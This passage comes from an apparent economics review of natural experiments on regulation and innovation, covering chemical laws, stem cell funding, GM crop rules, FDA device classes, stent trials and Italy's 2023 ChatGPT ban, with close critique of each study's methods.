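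The weak version has good support, including Dugoua's results and evidence on prices. Dugoua cites estimates that a 10% rise in energy prices leads to about 3.5% more energy-saving patents in the long run, and that a 10% rise in fuel prices leads to 8% to 10% more patents on clean cars. The strong version has mixed support. Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer found in 1997 that American industries spent more on R&D when their compliance costs rose, but did not obtain more patents. In a 2013 review, Stefan Ambec and co-authors called the evidence fairly clear for the weak version and mixed for the strong version.

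The strong version is hard to test because it requires estimating the profits firms would have made without the rule. It also covers only "well-designed" rules, so a supporter can blame any failure on the design. One objection is that a firm should not need a law to make it pursue an invention that pays for itself. The usual reply is that managers overlook opportunities, or that no firm wants to move first.

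The CFC case only partly fits the second reply. Manufacturers dropped their early research around 1981 because they expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs. The treaty raised costs for every producer at once, so no firm had to fear cheaper rivals. That made research profitable under the treaty, but it didn't necessarily leave firms richer than if they had gone on selling CFCs. Dugoua argues, more convincingly, that innovation made the next round of cuts cheaper, and that governments then agreed to a ban they had thought too expensive in 1987. That can make a rule worth having even if the strong version is false.

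### REACH and its deadlines

REACH has been in force since June 2007. Any company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a chemical a year in the EU must register it and show that people can use it safely. For chemicals already on the market, the deadline depended mainly on volume. Companies had to register those above 1,000 tonnes a year by 2010, those above 100 tonnes by 2013 and the rest by 2018. Some especially hazardous chemicals had to meet the 2010 deadline at lower volumes.

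Researchers could treat these deadlines as a case of staggered adoption. From 2013 to 2018, a company that made 110 tonnes of a chemical a year had to have registered it, while a company that made 90 tonnes could wait. A study could compare how often chemicals in the two groups disappeared from the market, or how often companies found new uses for them. But companies had known the dates since 2006, so they probably acted before them. They could also cut output to stay under a limit, which is a problem for any study based on size thresholds. And larger volumes require more safety tests, so the two companies would face different costs as well as different dates.

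The European Commission reviewed REACH in 2013 and 2018, and its conclusions about innovation relied largely on surveys and interviews. Companies reported that registration took money and staff away from research but taught them more about their own chemicals. These answers help show how the law might affect innovation, but they can't be used to measure the total effect. They leave out companies that gave up, as the survey of app developers about the GDPR left out developers who did. Companies that expect a review to shape the law also have an incentive to complain.

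The same debate continues in *A turning point in European chemicals policy* (Ujaczki and Backmann, 2026), which contrasts the pride many people take in Europe's strict system with the view that it has hampered manufacturing and innovation. Backmann works for Roche, a drug company that has to comply with the rules.

### The lists of dangerous chemicals

Researchers have made more use of another part of REACH. The EU keeps a Candidate List of "substances of very high concern", such as those that cause cancer or build up in the body. It moves some of them to an Authorisation List, and nobody may use these without permission after a set date. An application costs about €200,000 for each use.

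The European Chemicals Agency's *Causal impacts of the REACH Authorisation process on the use of substances* (2021) shows why raw consumption figures alone are not enough to measure REACH's effect. EU consumption of a group of products that includes chromium compounds fell sharply after several of these compounds were added to the Candidate List in late 2010, but the deep recession Europe had just been through could explain the fall equally well.

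The agency therefore studied 97 chemicals in Sweden, where companies must report their volumes each year. By 2016 all 97 were on the Candidate List, and 36 had moved on to the Authorisation List. Using a relative of the synthetic control method, the agency estimated that moving to the Authorisation List cut volumes by 41%. The agency calls this a strong finding, but the 90% confidence interval runs from 3% to 64%, so the true effect could be almost nothing or very large.

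The comparison chemicals were also under pressure, because companies knew that any chemical on the Candidate List might be added to the Authorisation List next. The estimate leaves out any effect of being put on the Candidate List, so it probably understates the combined effect of the two lists. Substitution would bias it the other way, because a factory that replaced a chemical on the Authorisation List with a similar one on the Candidate List would add to the comparison volume, and its workers might be no safer.

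Volumes are only a proxy for exposure. The agency's second case study uses a slightly closer measure, the amount factories released into wastewater. Releases of 1,2-dichloroethane, an industrial solvent, fell by about 66% from 2011 to 2017, and the agency thinks it plausible that the listing caused the drop. Similar analyses of two other groups of chemicals gave no robust result. One positive result in three analyses is weak evidence, especially since the agency would naturally highlight it.

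Biggi's *Risk, Precaution, and Regulation in Chemical Search and Innovation* attributes to REACH a 39.8% rise in compounds per patent and a 23% rise in new compounds per patent. Chemists may have searched more widely for safer materials, or lawyers may have claimed more alternatives in each patent in case regulators restricted one of them. Because both figures are per patent, they would not show a fall in the number of patents filed.

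*Steering responsible innovation* (Biggi 2024) uses a better design, a staggered difference-in-differences based on the different dates at which chemicals joined the list of substances of very high concern. It measures the list's effect on the novelty and toxicity of patented chemicals. But regulators list a chemical because evidence of harm has built up, and that evidence could turn inventors away from it even without a listing. Each proposed listing also goes through a 45-day public consultation, so inventors can react before the listing date. Like Dugoua's study, this design is better at showing where inventors shifted their work than whether they invented more.

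### When the law exempts old chemicals

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let about 62,000 industrial chemicals already on the market stay there without new tests. The maker of a new chemical had to notify the EPA before starting production, and the agency could ask for data or block production. Congress amended the law in 2016 to require the EPA to review existing chemicals, starting with those of highest priority, but they generally stay on sale in the meantime.

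This arrangement can favour an old product over a safer new one. Suppose an old solvent poisons 20 workers a year and a new one would poison five. If the new solvent would earn its maker $2 million above production costs, but testing and delay would cost $3 million, the maker will drop it and the 15 avoidable poisonings a year will continue. The old solvent's owner pays nothing for tests and gains from the loss of a competitor.

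Because of the exemption, comparing accidents involving new chemicals, which the EPA has screened, with accidents involving old ones could also make the law look more effective than it is. The new chemicals would probably look safer, but the screening keeps some safer chemicals off the market and so increases the use of old ones, which is a spillover onto the comparison group. Total harm could be higher than it would be without the law, even if every screened chemical is safer than the one it would replace.

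Europe used to have a similar split between old and new chemicals. Companies had to test chemicals that came to market after 1981, while little was known about the more than 100,000 older ones, according to ITWissen's *registration, evaluation, and authorisation of chemicals (REACh)*, an online glossary entry. REACH ended the distinction. It also raised the annual volume at which a new chemical needs testing from 10 kilograms to one tonne. REACH therefore made it cheaper to launch new chemicals in small volumes and more expensive to keep old ones on the market.

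If the old split had been holding back new chemicals, launches in Europe should have risen after 2007 relative to the United States, where the split remained. Counting launches in both places could test this in principle. But the financial crisis began within months of REACH, and Europe recovered more slowly than the United States, so the comparison would have the same weakness as the studies of venture investment under the GDPR.

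## Biotechnology rules: stem cells, gene-edited crops and medical devices

Many chemical laws cover a list of substances, so researchers can compare listed substances with unlisted ones. Some biotechnology rules allow a similar comparison. In 2001 the US government limited its funding for one narrow field of stem cell research but not for neighbouring fields. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates American drugs and medical devices, has moved some types of device to lighter rules but not other, similar types. The EU's rules on genetically modified crops cover every member state and nearly every modified plant, so their effect on innovation is much harder to measure.

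### The limits on stem cell funding

Embryonic stem cells can develop into any of the body's more than 200 cell types, but obtaining them destroys an embryo. In 1998 James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin became the first to isolate them from human embryos. Thomson used money from a biotechnology company, because Congress had barred federal funding for research that creates or destroys embryos. In August 2000 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, invited proposals for research on existing cell lines, which are populations of cells that laboratories keep growing. George W. Bush became president before the NIH had made any grants, and his administration put the proposals on hold. In August 2001 Bush announced that scientists could use federal money only to study lines that already existed.

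The policy was a condition on funding, although Medical Xpress (2019), a science news site, called it a ban when reporting on Simcha Jong's study of it. Companies, charities and states could still pay for any kind of stem cell research, although a few states, such as Louisiana, had restrictions of their own. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) point out in *Growing Stem Cells* that the policy also opened the first clear route to federal money for human embryonic stem cell research, which received about $24 million in 2005. The condition still mattered because mouse cells had contaminated most of the approved lines, so few of them were useful for treating people. A scientist who studied approved lines with federal money and newer lines with private money also had to run two separate laboratories.

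Whether the policy helped or hurt American research depends on the counterfactual. The policy increased funding compared with the years before 2001, when the government had funded none of this work, but cut it compared with what scientists had come to expect in 2000. Furman and colleagues instead compared American research with how much Americans would have done if they had kept pace with the rest of the world as well as they did in RNA interference, a method of switching off genes. American scientists had also pioneered that field in 1998, and its funding rules did not change. Its methods are so different from those of stem cell research that laboratories couldn't easily switch between the two fields, which limits spillover.

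The team started from 16 landmark papers on human embryonic stem cells, which the NIH had listed in a report shortly before Bush's announcement, and 51 on RNA interference. They counted the later papers that cited each one, year by year, and separated those by American authors from those by authors elsewhere. In simplified form, their estimate is

effect = (US change − change elsewhere) for stem cells − (US change − change elsewhere) for RNA interference

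with the changes in percentage terms. This is a triple difference, like the one that economists used for venture deals after the GDPR. Subtracting the change elsewhere removes the worldwide boom in stem cell research, and subtracting the figure for RNA interference removes the general decline in America's share of world science.

By this measure, American output fell short by 51% in 2001, 59% in 2002 and 2003, and 29% from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically significant.

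Rich universities and international teams drove the recovery. Output from the 25 leading American universities fell by about 33% on average and recovered almost completely after 2003, while output from other American institutions fell by about 46% and recovered only partly. American papers with foreign coauthors fell behind only in 2001. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. State funding came too late to start the recovery, since New Jersey, the first state to award research grants, did so in December 2005. The policy therefore seems to have shifted research toward scientists who could find other funding, much as the ozone treaty redirected chemists, and its effect on total output seems to have mostly faded.

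The size of the initial fall is less certain. Furman and colleagues estimate that a project takes six months to a year from start to publication, so an announcement in August 2001 could have affected very few of that year's papers. They attribute the fall in 2001 to uncertainty after the 2000 presidential election, which was not settled until that December. With the same delay, this uncertainty could have affected papers only from the middle of 2001. A fall of half seems too large and too early for either explanation. The field was also very small at the time, so chance may have played a part.

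The choice of comparison group also matters. RNA interference research grew much faster than stem cell research after 2000, and nearly three quarters of its landmark papers came from the US, compared with 5 of the 16 on stem cells. If Americans were unusually well placed to benefit from the boom in RNA interference, the counterfactual is too high. Furman and colleagues got similar results when they used other papers from the same journal issues as the comparison group, which reduces this concern.

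A comparison with research on adult and animal stem cells raises more doubt, because it shows a significant American shortfall only in 2002 and 2003. The researchers give this comparison little weight, since scientists who could not get money for work on human embryonic cells may have switched to other stem cells. But switching would have raised American output in the comparison field and made the shortfall look larger, whereas the comparison found a smaller one. American work on other stem cells therefore seems to have lagged too. The policy may have caused that lag, because many laboratories used several kinds of stem cell together. If American stem cell science was losing ground for some other reason, the main estimate is too large.

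None of these figures measures the destruction of embryos, the harm that Bush's supporters wanted to prevent. Measuring it would require counts of the embryos that laboratories used in the US and abroad.

### Field trials and the European approvals freeze

A company needs official approval to sell or plant a genetically modified crop in the EU. The last approval for planting in the 1990s came in October 1998, and governments then refused to consider new ones until they had agreed on stricter rules. The freeze lasted until 2004. Companies could still apply to run field trials, and the number of applications is the usual proxy for European research on modified crops.

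GMWatch (2002), a group that campaigns against these crops, published yearly counts from Germany's Robert Koch Institute:

| | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications for EU field trials | 245 | 250 | 251 | 248 | 145 | 70 |

The numbers come from a campaign group's website, which is not an ideal source, but they seem sound. The full series adds up to 1,810 applications from 1991 to 2002, close to the 1,813 that the European Commission (2008) counted under the directive that governed trials for nearly all of that time.

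Applications for GM crop field trials in the EU fell by 72% in two years, after barely changing for three years. CORDIS's *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials*, from the EU's research news service, describes a survey in which companies and institutes named the unclear legal situation as the main cause. According to a *Nature Biotechnology* report that GMWatch reposted, two thirds of the large companies had cancelled at least one project, while the US still received between 900 and 1,100 trial notifications a year.

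The freeze very likely caused some of the fall, but we can't tell how much by comparing Europe with America. One reason is that companies can move their trials across the Atlantic, so the freeze may have affected the American figures too. The German chemicals firm BASF moved its plant research to the United States in 2012, according to Farmers Weekly's *Number of GM field trials in Europe in decline*. A bigger problem is that public hostility to modified food helped cause the freeze and would have reduced trials without it, so the freeze is not a clean natural experiment. European governments stopped approvals because many voters disliked modified food, and a company that expects shoppers to refuse its maize has a reason to cancel trials whatever the law says. Protesters also destroyed trial plots.

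Research did not recover when the freeze ended. The Commission counted 431 applications under the newer directive in its 2008 report, fewer than 100 a year, and Farmers Weekly reported in 2012 that applications had been falling again since 2009. If the freeze had been the only obstacle, the number should have risen well above that. Either lasting public hostility or the strict rules that replaced the freeze would explain the low level, and the counts can't separate the two.

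### A better comparison, for yields

The most credible study of rules on genetically modified crops, Hansen and Wingender's *National and global impacts of genetically modified crops* (2022), measures harvests. It uses the fact that modified seed exists for only a few crops and that only some countries allow farmers to plant it. *Better Understanding Triple Differences Estimators* (2025), which re-analyses the study, lists the four crops as cotton, maize, soybean and rapeseed. By 2019, 29 countries allowed commercial planting and another 42 allowed only imports.

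Suppose maize yields rise by 20% and wheat yields by 10% in a country that allows modified maize. In a country that bans modified crops, maize yields rise by 12% and wheat yields by 10%. The estimated effect of modified seed on maize yields is (20 − 10) − (12 − 10) = 8 percentage points. The effect of good weather in one country cancels out if it helps both crops equally, and the effect of better maize breeding cancels out if it reaches both countries.

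Hansen and Wingender found that genetically modified crops raised yields, especially in poor countries. Without these crops, the world would have needed 3.4% more cropland to produce as much as it did in 2019. They also estimate that bans on planting have limited the worldwide gain to a third of what it could have been. This estimate is less certain because it extrapolates from countries that planted modified seed to countries that did not.

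The same design would work badly for measuring effects on innovation. A seed company develops a new trait for the world market, so if Europe closes its market, the company may do less research everywhere, including in the countries used as the comparison group. Wheat may not be an unaffected crop either, because European rules might be one reason companies have not brought modified wheat to farmers. No study of European crop innovation seems to have solved this problem, so statements about how much research the EU has lost rest on trial counts, surveys and interviews.

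### Gene editing: the 2018 ruling and the 2026 reform

Gene editing, most often with a tool called CRISPR, can change a plant's existing genes without adding foreign DNA. French farming and environmental groups went to court over a French rule that exempted gene-edited, herbicide-resistant plants from the law on modified organisms. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the law covered them. *The Legal Framework*, from Germany's national academy of sciences, the Leopoldina, explains that European regulation depends mainly on the process a breeder used rather than on the resulting plant. Edited plants therefore had to go through the same risk assessment and approval as plants with a gene from another species.

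Managing IP's *European GMO ruling stems CRISPR patent pool efforts* reports that some agricultural firms had been planning a joint licensing scheme for the essential CRISPR patents but stopped soon after the ruling. Their in-house lawyers said the ruling had made the patents less valuable. This is useful evidence of how the ruling could discourage investment, though the lawyers' employers had wanted a different ruling.

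Patent counts don't give a reliable estimate of the effect of the July 2018 European ruling on edited crops. American filings don't make a good baseline, because American rules were changing at almost the same time. In 2017 the US Department of Agriculture withdrew a plan to overhaul its biotechnology rules, which left the status of edited plants uncertain until 2019. *Inside Green Innovation*, a report by the patent law firm Appleyard Lees, suggests that this may have caused a drop in American filings in 2017 and 2018. If so, comparing European and American filings before and after the ruling would understate its harm, because American filings were falling too. Companies also file in several countries at once, so where they file is a poor guide to where they did the research. Edited crops were spreading fast worldwide, and Wesseler and Purnhagen (2020), in *EU Regulation of New Plant Breeding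 Technologies and Their Possible Economic Implications*, describe the techniques as already in wide use. European filings could therefore have kept rising even if the ruling had held them back.

The EU loosened these rules with a regulation adopted on 17 June 2026, described in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026). Gene-edited plants that meet criteria of equivalence to conventionally bred ones follow a simplified procedure, while the rest stay under the law on genetically modified organisms, with some changes. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), breeders can still patent edited plants, and the rules also cover imports. The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026, but most of its provisions apply only later.

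The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) promises plants that resist pests and a changing climate, give higher yields and need less pesticide. Researchers will be able to test parts of this better than they could test the freeze. They could compare plants that qualify for the simplified procedure with plants that stay under the old law, or with edited farm animals and microorganisms, which do not qualify. But a breeder who would have made a large edit may make a smaller one to qualify. That moves a plant from the comparison group to the simplified group, so the estimated effect would be too large. The reform also took several years to pass, which gave companies time to prepare, so a study that takes 2025 as its "before" year would probably miss some of the response.

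### Medical devices under lighter rules

The FDA puts medical devices into three classes by risk. The maker of a Class I device generally has only to register its factory. The maker of a Class II device usually has to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. A Class III device needs approval based on clinical evidence. A survey of 204 mostly young companies put the average cost at $24 million for Class II and $75 million for Class III. Companies that want lighter rules have an interest in reporting high figures, but the difference between the classes is clearly large.

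Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied what happened when the FDA moved whole types of medical device into a less strictly regulated class. The FDA moved 12 types, including a type of soft contact lens, from Class III to Class II on its own initiative. Following a law passed by Congress, the FDA also moved 56 types, such as ventilator tubing, from Class II to Class I. It chose these 56 by their average number of past accident reports, using a cutoff it had not disclosed. Companies rarely knew which types would move or when.

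Choosing devices for deregulation because they have had few accidents creates a bias. Some of those devices were lucky, so their accidents will tend to rise afterward and deregulation will look more dangerous than it is. The bias therefore works against a finding that deregulation is safe. Rogers reduces it by choosing comparison devices with similar records. Factory safety inspections that follow a bad year create the opposite bias, because accidents would tend to fall anyway.

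He ran difference-in-differences with three comparison groups. One contained devices with similar numbers of patents and accidents before the change, one contained devices for similar ailments, and one contained devices that the FDA moved down only after the study period. The regulated and comparison devices followed similar trends for a decade before the change. The main results are these:

| Outcome | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
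|---|---|---|
| Patents | up by at least 140% | up 62%, but not significant in Rogers's preferred comparison |
| New firms entering | up 600% | up 72% |
| Price of procedures using the device | no clear change | down 32% |
| Serious accidents | no clear change | hospitalizations down 61% to 71% |

The 600% rise started from a low base. Before the change, about one new firm entered each Class III device type every ten years, so the estimate implies about seven afterwards. The entrants seem to have been real newcomers, since only one of the 20 new spinal implant makers that Rogers checked was a subsidiary of an existing company.

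The price result depends heavily on how devices are matched to medical procedures. Rogers used insurance payments for procedures as a proxy for device prices, because no good record of device prices exists for those years. The 32% fall comes from an AI model's matches, which covered 15 of the 56 deregulated device types. Matches by professional medical coders covered 48 types and gave a fall of only about 13%. Other AI models judged the AI's matches more accurate than the coders', so the larger figure may be right, but 13% to 32% is a fairer summary.

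The finding of "no clear change" in accidents for the Class III devices is also weak evidence that accidents stayed the same. The preferred estimate shows a rise in hospitalizations large enough to matter, but with only twelve types of device, the study has little statistical power to distinguish such a rise from chance.

### How liability can replace approval

Rogers attributes the surprising fall in accidents after deregulation to device makers' greater exposure to lawsuits. In the 1990s American courts often shielded the makers of Class II devices from injury claims because the FDA had cleared their products. Makers of Class I devices had no clearance to cite, so deregulation removed this protection.

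Suppose a device injures ten people a year, each injury does $1 million of harm, and a redesign costing $3 million a year would halve the injuries. If the legal shield defeats nine claims in ten, the redesign saves the maker only $0.5 million a year in damages, so the maker has no financial reason to adopt it. Without the shield, the redesign saves $5 million a year and is worth adopting. But a small company with $2 million in assets can lose at most that much before it goes bankrupt, so it still has no financial reason to spend $3 million. Liability therefore encourages safer design only in firms with enough assets to lose.

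Several findings fit this account. After deregulation, large firms became much more likely to patent safety features, and accidents fell less among small firms than among large ones. The share of lawsuits against small device makers that ended in bankruptcy rose sharply. In 2015 the FDA deregulated another group of devices that had never had the legal shield, and their safety did not change.

Marginal Revolution's *FDA Deregulation Increases Safety and Innovation and Reduces Prices* (2022) offers a different explanation, that innovation itself makes devices safer. In this view, the Class II equivalence test compares each new device with an old one, so makers avoid newer and safer technology that might fail. This could also explain why safety improved only when devices left Class II, since a device that moves from Class III to Class II starts to face the equivalence test. The 2015 episode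 is evidence against this explanation, because leaving Class II should have made those devices safer too, but they may not have had time to improve before Rogers's data end in 2019.

Recorded accidents may have fallen because of changes in reporting, a possibility Rogers treats too lightly. The counts come from an FDA database of reports by manufacturers and hospitals. A company that fears lawsuits has a reason to blame an injury on someone else or leave it unreported, and large companies have the most to lose. Recorded accidents fell most at large firms after deregulation, as they would if exposure to lawsuits discouraged reporting. Rogers argues that the 2015 episode makes reporting bias unlikely, but exposure to lawsuits did not change then, so companies had no new reason to hide anything. His conclusion has better support from the FDA's strict enforcement of the reporting duty and the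 approximate doubling of patents mentioning safety. Real safety gains seem more likely than not, though perhaps smaller than 61%.

Deaths were too rare to show conclusively whether deregulation reduced them. The 56 deregulated device types had each caused about 0.2 recorded deaths a year, or roughly 11 in total. The estimated fall of 40% to 70% would mean four to eight fewer deaths a year.

Rogers also tried to estimate how old a type of device should be before the FDA relaxes its rules. Safety improved more for older types, and the fitted lines suggest that moving a device from Class III to Class II stops being risky after about 30 years, and from Class II to Class I after about 63. The 63-year figure is a rough guess at best, because in a version that uses the number of serious accidents, the link with age for moves from Class II to Class I is not statistically distinguishable from zero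 (p = 0.289). All the estimates concern devices that the FDA had judged to be relatively safe for their class, so they don't show what would happen if it relaxed the rules for a new type of heart valve.

### What testing before approval is worth

In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2020) studied a riskier product, the coronary stent, which is a small tube that holds a narrowed heart artery open. The EU leaves approval to private organizations that check whether a stent is safe, while the FDA also requires proof that it works, usually from a large randomized trial. The study used monthly records of the stents that doctors implanted in American and European hospitals from 2004 to 2013.

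On average, European doctors had 39 stents to choose from and American doctors had 11. Stents sold in both markets reached Europe ten months earlier. But only 20% of the stents sold solely in Europe had a published trial, compared with 85% of those the FDA approved. The published trials averaged 280 patients for the Europe-only stents and 1,313 for the FDA-approved ones, so the trials of FDA-approved stents measured performance about twice as precisely (√(1,313 ÷ 280) ≈ 2.2).

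To see whether the extra testing was useful, Grennan and Town compared stents used in European hospitals that were in American trials at the time with stents that were not. Doctors' use of the stents in trials became steadier and rose on average, while use of the others did neither. The most natural explanation is that doctors learned from the American trials which stents to trust. The comparison would be misleading if companies put stents into American trials because their quality was unusually uncertain, since there would then be more to learn about them. But when they first went on sale, both groups were about equally uncertain in their clinical results and in how much doctors used them.

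Grennan and Town then used a structural model to estimate how much testing would be best. In the model, American requirements were statistically indistinguishable from the ideal, while European patients and companies together would have gained 3% to 7% from trials at least 16 months longer. If the US had cut its requirements to the European level, welfare in Europe would have fallen by 6.4%, because Europeans learn from American trials without paying for them. Because of this spillover, equally good patient outcomes in Europe and the US would not show that the American trials were useless.

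The model measures benefits by what doctors chose, which works only if they chose well for their patients. It also leaves out safety tests, which both regions require, and accounts only roughly for how the cost of trials affects the number of new stents. Stents were also a favourable case for testing, because their quality varied a lot and nobody in Europe systematically recorded how patients fared with each one. Grennan and Town found almost no sign that doctors learned from using stents. If monitoring after approval could provide as much information as a trial at no cost, the gain in the model would be 15% to 18%, since patients would get new stents sooner without the extra risk. This fits with Rogers's finding that relaxed rules worked best for old devices, whose faults doctors already knew.

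Drug approval involves a similar trade-off, and Grennan and Town compare the extra American trials for stents to the large final phase of drug testing. In 1992, Congress began letting the FDA charge companies fees to fund faster drug review. Faster review is a different kind of change because companies run the same trials and only the decision comes sooner. Grennan and Town note that earlier studies of the FDA, including 2008 work by Olson and by Philipson and colleagues, relied on market entry dates and later withdrawals.

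Those two records allow a rough calculation of both access and safety. In a hypothetical example, faster review brings ten drugs to patients a year earlier. Nine of them each save 300 years of life in that year, and the tenth causes the loss of 1,000 before the FDA withdraws it, so the net gain is 1,700 years of life. The true gain could be larger, because a slower review might also have missed the tenth drug's danger. It could also be smaller, because withdrawal records omit drugs that stay on sale despite working less well than doctors believe or having side effects that a longer review would have caught.

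## Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT

Italy banned ChatGPT, the chatbot made by the American company OpenAI, for four weeks in the spring of 2023. The first study of the ban came out before it ended. By contrast, economists needed almost ten years of hospital records to study how much testing a stent should have.

On 20 March 2023, a bug showed ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations (Chiara, 2025). On 30 March, the president of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, signed an urgent order under the GDPR that temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. CR-online's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA* gives the authority's reasons in English. The authority objected to the breach, to what it considered unlawful collection of personal data, and to the lack of a system for checking children's ages. OpenAI could hardly run a chatbot for Italians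 without processing their data, so from 31 March it blocked visitors with Italian internet addresses.

On 11 April, Garante Privacy ordered nine measures in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) and promised to suspend the ban once OpenAI had carried out the first seven, due by 30 April. For example, OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data for training and let people object. It restored the service on 28 April.

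The ban attracted researchers because it comes close to a natural experiment. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, point out that the regulator gave no warning and acted over privacy, not ChatGPT's effect on Italian productivity. The block covered the whole country on one day, when many people already used the chatbot. In many studies of AI tools, early adopters are often more skilled or motivated than other people. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, argue that taking a tool away from everyone at once removes this self-selection. Because the service came back, most effects of losing it should fade after 28 April.

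### Four estimates

Three of the four main studies use GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code and which keeps a dated public record of their work. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that Italian developers' output fell by about half for two business days and then recovered. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) found no overall effect, but better work from less experienced developers. Bonabi and colleagues found a modest loss. The fourth study, by Bertomeu and colleagues, looked at share prices.

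| Study | Sample | Comparison group | Period | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | about 8,200 GitHub users | Austria, France | two business days before and after | chance of publishing a software release down about 50% |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | about 36,400 GitHub users | Austria, France, Spain | four business days before and after | no clear overall change; less experienced users about 10% more likely to be active at first |
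| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | 88,022 GitHub users | France, Portugal | eight weeks before, four during, four after | code output down 6.4% during the ban |
| Bertomeu and colleagues, 2023 | 228 listed Italian firms | 228 similar firms in the EU and UK | 31 March to 28 April | shares of firms more exposed to AI about 9% behind |

The 50% figure covers only releases, which are finished versions of a program published for others to download. It also covers only developers who listed a company or other organisation on their profile. Such a developer had a 2.4% chance of publishing a release on a given day, and the estimated fall was 1.2 percentage points. The sample had about 960 of these developers in Italy, so the effect comes to roughly 23 fewer releases over two days.

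Kreitmeir and Raschky tested four measures of output separately for developers with and without an organisation. In the first two days, only the result for releases by developers with an organisation was statistically significant. If the ban had done nothing and the eight tests were independent, at least one would still have been significant at the usual 5% level about a third of the time. Discover's *How Italy's Ban on ChatGPT Revealed That Coders Already Rely On It* (2023) brought the finding to a wide audience. The 2024 paper states that it replaces the earlier one, so the 50% figure is not a current estimate.

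In the later paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky measured whether a developer did any productive work on GitHub on a given day. The 95% interval for all Italian users runs from a fall of about 4% to a rise of about 9%, which rules out a halving of general activity. Developers with accounts opened in 2017 or later became more active, and project owners accepted more of their proposed code changes. Italians overall became about a third less likely to close an issue, which usually means fixing a reported bug, though closing issues was already rare.

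They explain the gains by arguing that ChatGPT's mistakes slowed beginners down. They cite a study of 517 programming questions in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers were wrong and readers missed the errors 39% of the time. This explanation is plausible for the models of early 2023, but the 46% rise in the acceptance measure, relative to its average, is hard to believe. If a third of these developers had been using ChatGPT, their own rate would have had to rise by about 140% within days of losing it.

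### A loss of 6.4%, or of 4%

Bonabi and colleagues counted each developer's weekly new projects, saved code changes and proposed changes. They matched Italian developers with similar ones in France and Portugal, and estimated that output fell by 6.4% during the ban and returned to its earlier level afterwards. The recovery is good evidence that the ban caused the fall, because a lasting Italian slump would have continued after the ban ended.

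The size of the fall is less certain. The paper reports Italian output for each week, relative to the comparison countries and to the last week before the ban. Output was about 6% higher seven and eight weeks before the ban and had drifted down to roughly the baseline by four weeks before. None of these early gaps is statistically significant, so Bonabi and colleagues conclude that the trends were parallel. But the main estimate compares the ban with all eight earlier weeks, including the higher early ones. The weekly figures average 0.953 during the ban and 1.018 before it, a ratio of 0.936, which is the reported 6.4% fall. Against the last four weeks before the ban, which average 0.993, the fall is only about 4%.

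The week-by-week pattern is also odd. Compared with the week before the ban, output was 7.9% lower in the first week, 2.9% in the second, 0.7% in the third and 7.4% in the fourth. Only the first and fourth figures are statistically significant. The first week ended on Good Friday, and the fourth contained Liberation Day, an Italian public holiday that fell on a Tuesday in 2023. Portugal also has a holiday on that date, but France doesn't. Bonabi and colleagues adjust for the number of working days in each country, but not for Italians who also took the Monday off. In their model, one extra working day raises weekly output by 6.9%, so a long weekend could easily produce a drop like the fourth week's.

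Their result for knowledge sharing, meaning code reviews, bug reports and discussions, is harder to accept. In the abstract, they attribute a 9.6% increase to ChatGPT access. But the ban did not significantly reduce sharing. The 9.6% is the rise above the pre-ban level after the service returned, and Italians had access to ChatGPT before the ban too. The researchers suggest that developers spent the time they regained on helping others, but that does not explain why they were not already doing so in February, before the ban.

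### Why the developer studies disagree

The findings differ most for beginners. Bonabi and colleagues found that novices' output fell by 15.2%, while Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced developers did more and better work.

Bonabi and colleagues' overall estimate hardly changes when they use only the first week of the ban, which contains the four days covered by the other study. The loss therefore doesn't seem to have grown over time, which weakens their explanation for the different results, that four days may miss effects that build up as a project goes on.

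The choice of outcome could in principle reconcile the two findings. Suppose that 20 out of 100 beginners are active on a normal day and make ten code changes each, but during the ban 22 are active and make eight changes each. The number of active beginners rises by 10%, while the number of changes falls from 200 to 176, or 12%. However, Kreitmeir and Raschky repeated their analysis with counts and say that the pattern was similar, so the choice of outcome can be only part of the explanation.

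The studies also define inexperience differently. Bonabi and colleagues count the newest quarter of accounts as novices, while the other study's less experienced group is about half the sample. Including more experienced developers should dilute a loss among novices, but it should not produce an overall gain unless those developers gained substantially. However, Bonabi and colleagues found no significant change among developers with intermediate experience.

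The comparison countries also differ, although all three GitHub studies include France. Kreitmeir and Raschky left out Good Friday but kept the Thursday before it, which is a holiday in most of Spain. Including that Thursday would make Italians look busier by comparison. They report that their results hold when any one country is dropped, so Spain can't be the whole explanation.

A more basic problem is that all three studies calculate their margins of error as though each developer were a separate test of the ban, although only one country lost access. With two comparison countries, Italy would show the largest fall by luck one time in three. The uncertainty is therefore much wider than the published intervals, and a gain of a few percent and a loss of a few percent may not conflict. The best way to find out would be to run both teams' methods on the same developers and days, then change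 one choice at a time.

### Getting around the block

Many Italians probably kept using ChatGPT. The block was based on Italian addresses, so people could get around it with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes a connection through another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared Italy with a synthetic control built from other EU countries. On the first working day of the ban, Google's 100-point index of searches for VPNs rose by 52 points relative to the synthetic control, and the gap narrowed over the next three days. Over that week, the number of Italians using hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals a user's location, rose by about 9%. Neither figure measures how many people reached ChatGPT this way.

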